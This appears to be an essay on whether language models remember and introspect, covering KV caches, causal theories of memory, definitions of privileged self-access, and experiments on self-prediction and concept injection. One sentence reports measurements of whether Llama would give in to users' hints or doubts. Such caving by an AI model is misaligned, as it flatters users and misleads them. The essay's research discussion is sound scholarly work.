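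A state that can be recomputed may still have been retained. Suppose engineers had secretly recorded everything that reached a woman's senses, and could use the recording to rerun her brain from birth. Her memory of breakfast would still be a memory, and the engineers would have another way to produce the same state. Likewise, a live cache does the same thing whether or not a transcript exists.

Engineers also use the word "memory" regardless of whether a state can be recomputed. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods for language models, classes the cache as working memory by default, and as long-term memory only if a program stores it and reuses it in later sessions. *Real Long-Term Memory for AI* (2026) describes a system that does this for up to 50 million tokens, although the model can attend to only 16,000 at a time. The system saves the keys and values on disk and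 restores them byte for byte, so the model doesn't have to process the text again. The word has a sensible technical meaning here, but that doesn't settle whether a model remembers in the sense that people do.

### The causal theory of memory

Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, sets out Martin and Deutscher's influential 1966 account of what separates remembering an event from merely representing it correctly. On their account, a person who remembers an event must have experienced it and must represent it with some accuracy. The experience must also have helped to produce a state in the person that later helps to produce the representation.

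Martin and Deutscher saw that this allows causes that are too indirect. In their example, Kent has an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident then destroys Kent's memory of the first, and Gray tells him what happened. Kent later forgets this conversation and believes he remembers the first accident. His account is accurate, and the first accident is one of its causes, but he has only relearned the story.

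They therefore added that the state produced by the original experience must help produce the person's later recollection of the event. They also required this state to be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered. Most philosophers now consider this last condition too specific and require only a memory trace, usually understood as a mental representation that links the experience to the recollection.

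Remembering in this sense doesn't require knowing that one is remembering. Martin and Deutscher describe a painter who believes he is inventing a scene but is painting one he saw in childhood. By the same standard, a model could remember an injected word while treating it as a guess. Lederman and Mahowald object that the concept may persist without the model recognizing it as injected. Their objection therefore counts more against introspection than against memory.

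### Live, rebuilt and copied caches

To apply the theory to a model, one has to treat a past computation as the event and leave open whether the model experiences anything. Suppose a model plans to end a line of verse with "rabbit", finishes the poem, and then reports the plan. Whether the report counts as remembering depends on the history of the cache:

| Cache in use when the model reports | Origin of the entries it reads | Does it remember planning the line? |
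|---|---|---|
| Live cache | Stored when the model planned the line | Yes, if the report uses those entries |
| Rebuilt by the same model | Stored when the model processed the finished text again | No, though it may remember the second pass |
| Computed from another model's poem | Stored when this model read the poem | No, because it never planned the line |
| Copied from the model that wrote the poem | Stored when the other model planned the line | No, because the plan was another model's |

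The answer in the first row is conditional because a model with a live cache might still infer the plan from the finished poem rather than use the stored one. Under the theory, a succession of states can link the experience to the recollection, and a program that restores the original numbers from disk continues that succession. A saved copy of the cache could therefore preserve the link across a break.

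A rebuilt cache resembles Kent's case because the original plan can affect the report only through the written words, which the network outputs and then reads back in. But Gray described the accident to Kent, whereas a poem doesn't describe the plan behind it. The model produces the plan again by running the same weights over the same words. It is more as if Kent had lost his memory, gone through an identical accident, and remembered that one. His account would fit both accidents, but it would draw only on the trace left by the second.

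As with concept injection, altering the plan's stored entries could change a report made from the live cache but not one made after a rebuild. Otherwise, the two reports will usually agree apart from rounding effects, so a user who returns to a conversation the next day can't tell from the answer whether the service kept the cache.

Beckmann and Butlin consider two ways to understand what happens when a new server rebuilds the cache. Each server might host a separate "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, which begins by reconstructing its predecessor's history. Alternatively, a single instance might continue through the interruption, because the earlier states produced the transcript that reliably restores them. They think rounding differences are probably too small to change the content of a plan like "rabbit". No experiment described here tested this, and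 Lorup's rebuilt caches led to different text in most cases. Rounding could change a plan that was nearly tied with another.

Beckmann and Butlin expect more to change when a different model takes over. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model might form its own plan and end the line with "habit". They conclude that such a conversation probably involves different minds, one after another.

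Birch has since replied to them in an article published by the AI welfare researcher Robert Long. *The Formula*, a blog post by Birch's critic Whit, quotes part of the reply. Birch argues that "plausibly continuing the same conversation as the same character" is clearly not enough for mental states to persist. That is a fair objection to counting any convincing successor as the same mind, but rerunning the same weights over the same text also restores nearly the same internal states. This requires the whole prefix to stay the same, including any hidden instructions at the start of the conversation.

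The philosopher Gareth Evans, whom Zakharova discusses, called a state "quasi-memory" if it seems like a memory but derives from someone else's past. The term suits a cache copied from another model, as when Loos and Eberle gave a base model the cache of a fine-tuned one. A model that reads another model's poem is in a different position, because it receives only the words and forms its own internal states in response.

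### Critics of the causal theory

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian denies that remembering requires a causal link to the original experience. In Langland-Hassan's summary, Michaelian holds that people remember whenever a reliable system for constructing episodes produces an accurate representation of an event from their past. Michaelian has come to think that remembering and relearning should not be distinguished. On this view, a rebuilt cache is no worse than a live one, because what matters is whether the model's reports are reliable. Gemini's claim that it had read its poem aloud several times would not count as remembering with either cache.

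Other critics say the causal theory wrongly assumes that each memory trace comes from one event and serves to recall only that event. Many researchers think that several experiences shape a single trace in the brain. Langland-Hassan compares such traces to stage props that a theatre reuses in different scenes. If these researchers are right, the trace alone can't determine which event a person is remembering.

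This criticism applies less directly to the cache of an ordinary transformer, which has a separate entry for each token, although each entry also mixes in information from earlier tokens. It applies more directly to the fixed-size state of a recurrent layer, and more directly still to the weights, since many training texts shape the same numbers.

Langland-Hassan keeps the causal requirement but drops the idea that each trace belongs to one event. In this theory, remembering is close to inference and combines traces with cues and other information. A model's account of its poem could count as remembering even if it combined a stored plan with guesses based on the finished words, as long as the account depended appropriately on the original planning.

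Bertrand Russell proposed a more radical alternative, in which a past experience causes a recollection directly across the intervening time, without a stored trace. Bernecker defends this idea against the objection that such causation is impossible, but argues that an analysis of memory needs traces. Russell's idea could be used to argue that a model remembers its original plan even after the program has deleted and rebuilt the cache. But this case has no causal gap to explain, because the stored transcript links the original run to the rebuild.

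### Whether rebuilding would repeat an experience

A speculative argument from an online forum starts from the assumption that transformers might have experiences. At any position, attention and the feed-forward part do the same calculation on the same inputs in prefill as in decoding. Nothing in the calculation depends on which of the two is taking place, so both should produce the same experience. During prefill, the model would then experience all the positions at once, and rebuilding a cache would recreate the original experience. The author suggests that operators who plan to keep running an AI after it has had a bad experience should preserve the cache so that the AI doesn't relive it.

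Besides the equality of the calculations, the argument assumes that experience depends only on what each component computes, not on timing or the physical process. If timing matters to experience, prefill and decoding could differ even though they store the same entries. Rounding also makes the inputs slightly different on real hardware, although such small differences seem unlikely to matter much.

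If the argument is right, it supports treating a rebuild of the cache as a new event. Reliving a bad experience is different from remembering it, and a model that answered from the rebuilt cache would be using traces of the repetition rather than the original computation.

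## Privileged access when an outsider can recompute the same states

Anyone who has the weights and the text can rebuild a model's ordinary states, whether or not the rebuilt states count as memories, so these states are not private in the way a person's thoughts are. Someone who claims that a model has privileged access to them has to specify which outsider the model has an advantage over and what kind of advantage it has.

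### Three outsiders

Suppose a model has written the first line of a couplet and already plans to end the second with "rabbit", and three people want to know the plan.

A reader with only the text can list words that rhyme with the first line and guess.

Someone with the text and a different language model can have that second model continue the poem, or train it on other couplets by the first. This works better the more alike the two models are, but the second model might still produce "habit".

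An outsider with the text and the same weights can recompute the states and search them for the plan, or let their own copy of the model finish the couplet. The model can have more information than the outsider only if someone has altered its activations or deleted part of the text, and if the outsider has neither the resulting cache nor a record of the change.

### The outsider in each definition

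Definitions of privileged access differ mainly in which outsider they compare the model with. *In-Context Neurofeedback* calls a quantity strictly privileged if the model's internal states encode it in a form the model can access, but an observer who sees only the input and output texts can't reliably recover it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) say a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not.

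Belinda Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, a post from an MIT research group, requires a model to explain itself better than a second model can with equal resources for training and answering. The second model can also see the first model's inputs and outputs. Li adds this condition because of self-simulation, in which a model works out what it would do in a situation and describes the result. A second model that can run the same simulations could describe the results just as well, so self-simulation alone gives no privileged access. Song and colleagues use the widest comparison, described at the start.

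| Definition | Outsider | What the outsider may use |
|---|---|---|
| *In-Context Neurofeedback* | Any observer | The model's input and output texts |
| Binder and colleagues | A stronger model | The first model's training data |
| Belinda Li | Another model | Equal resources, plus the first model's inputs and outputs |
| Song and colleagues | Any third party | Any process that takes no more computation |

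A model could easily meet the first definition and fail the last. Any intermediate result that a reader can't guess from the text would count as privileged under the first definition, although someone with the weights could recompute it.

### Models that predict their own behaviour

Binder and colleagues asked models about their behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, they gave a model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of its continuation. If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, and they checked the answer by separately running the model on the original prompt.

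Without special training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly in 32.6% of cases, about as often as if it had always given the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised this to 49.4% on kinds of prompts it hadn't seen in training. Llama 3.1 70B, trained the same way, predicted itself correctly in 48.5% of cases. The researchers then trained each model on the same number of examples of the other's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly in only 31.8% of cases, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly in 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so this advantage can't come from one being more capable. More data didn't remove it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

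Two further results are harder to explain by memorized examples. The training examples contained only each prompt's most likely answer, but the models also learned to predict how often they would give other answers. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict a 70% probability that the second letter of its answer is "a". Llama's mean error on these predictions fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after training on its own behaviour, while training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7%, although the new training included no hypothetical questions.

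The advantage had limits. GPT-3.5 predicted its own behavior only 0.8 points better than another model did. Models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better (76.5%) than Llama itself (74.5%) at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's hints or doubts.

In the comments on the researchers' post, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a sceptic suggested that training merely teaches a model to ignore the hypothetical wording, so that it treats "What would be the third letter of your response?" as "What is the third letter of the answer?" The model's prediction would then match its response because it had answered the same question twice. One of the researchers replied that even this could teach a model something about itself, just as people can learn about their values by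 imagining what they would do in a moral dilemma. For example, a model that finds it would choose the more profitable option has learned about its own preferences.

Both sides can be right, because the result depends on the choice of outsider. The second model had seen many examples of the first model's behaviour but couldn't run it on the test question. Someone with the weights can run it on that question and read the second letter of "Fuji", which gives the right answer almost every time at a temperature of 0. Binder and colleagues themselves point out that running the model would be simpler than asking it. Running it takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question, so the result doesn't seem to meet Song and colleagues' definition, although they cite it as evidence of privileged self-access.

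The published version of *Looking Inward* (2025) describes the result as evidence for privileged access, whereas the first version called it evidence for introspection. Either way, the experiment doesn't test access to earlier states. Each question starts a new conversation, so the cache contains nothing from the run the model is asked to predict, and any advantage must come from the weights.

The same is true of a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes as the most carefully controlled positive result of this kind. They trained GPT-4o to choose between products for 100 imaginary people, using randomly chosen preferences that the training data never stated. In a separate conversation, the model reported how much each product attribute mattered to a person's choices, and its reports correlated at 0.54 with the preferences that guided those choices. A reader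 of that conversation alone couldn't have known the preferences, but an outsider who could run the model could estimate them from many choices, as the researchers did. The model may also have stored a description of its preferences during training, in which case it would be recalling a fact rather than observing a decision.

### Models that explain their own features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave the outsider much more. They took features of Llama 3.1 8B, meaning directions in its residual stream that respond to particular kinds of text, and trained several models to describe them. Each model received the feature's vector directly as input, with a learned conversion if its own vectors had a different length. One score compares the descriptions with reference descriptions. The other tests descriptions of whole activations,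 by how well they predict which words match the activation. Both have a maximum of 100:

| Model giving the description | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (copy of the model described) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (best conversion) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

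Llama 3.1 8B described its own activations much better than the larger Llama or Qwen did, but its close relatives described them about as well. The advantage seems to come from sharing a format for internal vectors rather than from being the same model. When the conversion was first trained to make the smaller Llama's vectors match the larger one's, the larger model's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8, which supports this explanation.

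The "self" in this experiment is also an outsider with the same weights. The researchers acknowledge that they left the original model unchanged and trained a copy to explain it. The experiment shows that a copy of a model is a good starting point for a tool that reads the original's states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* similarly objects that the advantage follows from the architecture and doesn't require a separate introspective process.

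Other studies leave out the comparison. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report low-level signals in their own activations. It draws no conclusion about privileged access in models without such training, and says that a test in its setting would require training a different model to make the same predictions. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universal or reliable.

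### Labels that the input already predicts

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel examined experiments in which researchers compute labels from a model's activations and ask the model to predict them. In a 2025 study by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama models read sentences about people's actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The researchers projected the activations for each sentence onto one direction and used the result to sort the sentences into two groups. They showed the models labeled examples, then asked them to label new sentences. Ji-An and colleagues took the models' success as evidence that models can monitor their own activations.

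The labels come from the model's activations, but the model may be able to predict the labels without observing those activations. If one group contains mostly unethical actions, the model can learn from the examples to give that group's label to unethical actions. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this in two ways.

For labels based on the main direction of variation in the activations, a simple linear classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The classifier was trained on the token vectors that enter the first layer, averaged over the sentence, which contain nothing the model computed from the sentence. Because these token vectors are part of the model's weights, the classifier had slightly more information than a reader with only the text.

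Other labels came from a classifier that Ji-An and colleagues had trained to recognize unethical actions from the activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel trained the same kind of classifier on randomly shuffled ethical labels. It still computed a definite label from each activation, but the label no longer had any obvious meaning. If the models could observe their activations in general, they should have been able to predict these labels too, but their accuracy dropped almost to that of always giving the most common label. This is evidence against a general ability, though a model might still have access to only a few meaningful directions.

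Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found the same problem in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, a prompt contradicts a fact the model knows, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The model then has to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly each answer is present in its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel trained classifiers on the token vectors of two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", without the rest of the prompt. On a balanced test set, where guessing gives 33%, the models were right in 39% to 47% of cases and the classifiers in 48% to 54%. The classifiers probably relied on properties such as how common a name is.

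The comparison shows that the task can be solved without access to internal states, so a model's success is not evidence of such access. It doesn't show that the models used the same cues as the classifiers, or that the classifiers learn better, since they learned from hundreds of examples and the models saw only 30.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* tried to remove textual cues by making a model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score computed from its activations, which it had to raise without being told what the score measured. A model could succeed only by changing its activations while writing the same words. Four models showed some statistically significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent. In one set of tests, the measured quantity rose by similar amounts whether the score rewarded an increase, rewarded a decrease or was random.

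### The data-processing inequality

The first version of *Can LLMs Introspect?*, from May 2026, expressed the requirement for privileged access as a formula. The input text $t$ should contain little information about the label $y$, and the hidden states $h(t)$ should contain a lot, so $I(t; y)$ should be low and $I(h(t); y)$ high.

For ordinary states, this is impossible if the formula is taken literally. With fixed weights, the hidden states are a function of the full text, so the data-processing inequality gives

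$$I(h(t); y) \le I(t; y).$$

If the researcher computes the label from the hidden states, the two sides are equal. For a label that splits the texts into two equal-sized groups, both are exactly 1 bit. This also applies to the experiment with shuffled labels. The first version says that shuffling brings the information between input and label close to zero, which is true of the shuffled labels used for training but not of the labels the trained classifier then computes from the activations.

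An appendix to the first version discusses the inequality and answers that the label depends on the interaction of $t$ with the weights $\theta$. A small example shows what this answer achieves. Suppose the text contains one bit, the weights contain another, and the label is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. A reader who has the text but doesn't know the weights can only guess:

$$I(t; y) = 0, \quad\text{but}\quad I(t, \theta; y) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

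The model's hidden state can contain the label, so the criterion is met for this reader, but only because the weights are treated as unknown. Someone who has the weights knows $\theta$ and can determine the label from the text alone. The appendix's answer therefore works against a reader with only the text, and to some extent against someone with a different model, but not against someone with the same weights. Even the reader with only the text could work out the bit in the weights from a single labelled example. Most experiments of this kind give many labelled examples, so an outsider can learn how the weights affect the labels without seeing the weights.

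A later version of the paper states in words that the label must depend on features of the hidden states that can't be recovered from the input alone, but it doesn't specify who is trying to recover them. For ordinary states, this condition makes sense only for an observer with limited computation or without the weights. If $t$ in the formula meant usable information for such an observer, the inequality would no longer rule out the criterion. The classifiers on token vectors already test this, since they measure what a very limited observer can extract from the input.

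The condition for privileged access can also hold when the states aren't a function of the text. After a concept injection, the hidden states contain information about the concept that the text doesn't, so the experiment meets the condition by design. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel agree, and therefore raise a different objection to injection experiments.

### Injections and odd prompts

In Lindsey's test, a model decides whether a researcher has injected a thought. A correct "yes" could mean that the model detected the injection, or only that it noticed something unusual. To separate these explanations, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added trials with no injection but an odd prompt made up of many lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi".

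When the only options were an injection or nothing, models often mistook odd prompts for injections. Gemma 3 27B never claimed an injection in normal trials. It claimed one in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and 48.5% of trials with an odd prompt. The researchers then offered "prompt manipulation" as a third option. With one version of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What happened | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
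|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Odd prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama reported something unusual in about 78% of injection trials, but its answers about the cause were almost evenly split. It still answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after an odd prompt. But detection rates varied widely between concepts, and with the other version of the question Llama's accuracy was near chance. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. These results come from the layer and injection strength that worked best for each model.

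A reader with only the text would have done better than the models on the odd prompts, because the cause is in the prompt. A model could also use the prompt to identify injections by elimination, if it detected something unusual that the prompt didn't explain. The failures therefore suggest that the models didn't combine what they detected with what they could read.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that a model could be aware of what its states contain without knowing where the content came from, so they don't conclude that models lack introspection. The test also provides little evidence about access to earlier states. The vector was added at every token of the final question, including the last, which produces the answer, so the model could respond to its present state.

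### An advantage in cost

A model might still have an advantage over someone with the same weights if it can get the information with less computation. Suppose that after 1,000 tokens of conversation, a user asks a 20-token question about the model's earlier processing. With a live cache, the model runs its layers at only the 20 new positions before it starts to answer. Someone who has only the text and the weights must run the layers at all 1,020 positions, then search the resulting states for the answer. If the model's answer is at least as reliable, this seems to be the kind of advantage Song and colleagues have in mind. They say that a model would introspect if it could infer its temperature from internal configurations that an outsider could examine only with a computationally intensive probe.

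This advantage depends on who has the cache. If the server discards it between turns, the model, like an outsider, must process all 1,020 positions. An outsider with a copy of the live cache has nothing to rebuild and only needs to do the search. Song and colleagues exclude savings that come only from better hardware, but storing a cache reduces the number of calculations, so those savings would count under their definition. Whether a model introspects could then depend on how long the server keeps its cache.

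A harder problem is that an outsider with the weights and the cache can ask a copy of the model the same question. Apart from rounding differences, the copy gives the same answer, and it uses the same amount of computation. If the definition counts this as a process available to a third party, no model can have privileged access. Song and colleagues do allow a third party to prompt the model and judge the text it produces, as in the temperature experiments, but they don't say whether asking for the self-report would count. It seems reasonable to exclude it, because the outsider would be relying on the ability under test. The self-report should then be compared with other ways of reading the states, such as trained classifiers or a search through the activations.

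The effort needed to build such tools also matters. Belinda Li argues that a model can explain itself with fewer training examples because it already works with its own internal vectors, while an outside model must first learn to interpret them. In the study by Li, Guo and colleagues, a trained copy of the model achieved results comparable to looking up the most similar known feature, with 0.8% as many examples. But a good tool can be used many times once it is built, so a fair comparison requires deciding how to divide the initial effort among those uses.

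No experiment described here compares the computation a model needs to report a stored state with the computation the best outside method needs. In such an experiment, researchers would ask a model about results it had computed earlier, and measure accuracy and computation for both the model and a tool with access to the same cache. A small classifier that reads one layer might easily outperform the model on a simple question with a fixed set of answers. The model has the best chance of outperforming outside methods on unexpected questions, for which nobody has built a tool. Even if the tool did better every time, the model's reports could still depend on its cache, so self-access doesn't require privileged access.

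### Why privileged access may not be enough

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel regard privileged access as necessary for introspection, but not sufficient. Everything a model does depends on its hidden states, including classifying a film review as positive or negative, which would not normally be called introspection. In their view, introspection also requires what they call second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, for instance that they are abnormal.

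A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a vector exceeds a threshold. It could detect injections reliably, and its output would depend directly on the model's state, but it wouldn't represent that state as a state of the model. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this rule from real self-monitoring. Stronger evidence would be that the signal responds to different kinds of abnormal processing, that the model uses it to become more cautious or correct itself, and that it can distinguish an injection from an unusually long vector with an ordinary cause.

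*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) makes a similar distinction between access and leakage. If a researcher disturbs the part of a model that does arithmetic, the disturbance may spread to the model's output, causing both mistakes in its sums and a report that something felt unusual about arithmetic. The disturbance might also change how the model understands the question about its state. Removing the disturbance before asking rules out this second explanation, and asking before the model has produced any arithmetic makes leakage less likely. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also removed their vector before asking, so their positive results can't come from the vector acting on the model as it read the question.

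Other accounts of introspection are less strict. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel mention philosophers who think that people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand other people's, or that they answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. On such views, a model that worked out its earlier plan from the poem might be introspecting, even without an inner monitor.

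A model could also have access to one kind of state and not to others. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes a hypothetical model trained to count how many times its residual stream is copied from one position to the next, at irregular intervals. The model would probably learn to count the copies well, but there is no clear reason why the attention heads it developed for this would help it report a planned rhyme or how certain it had been.
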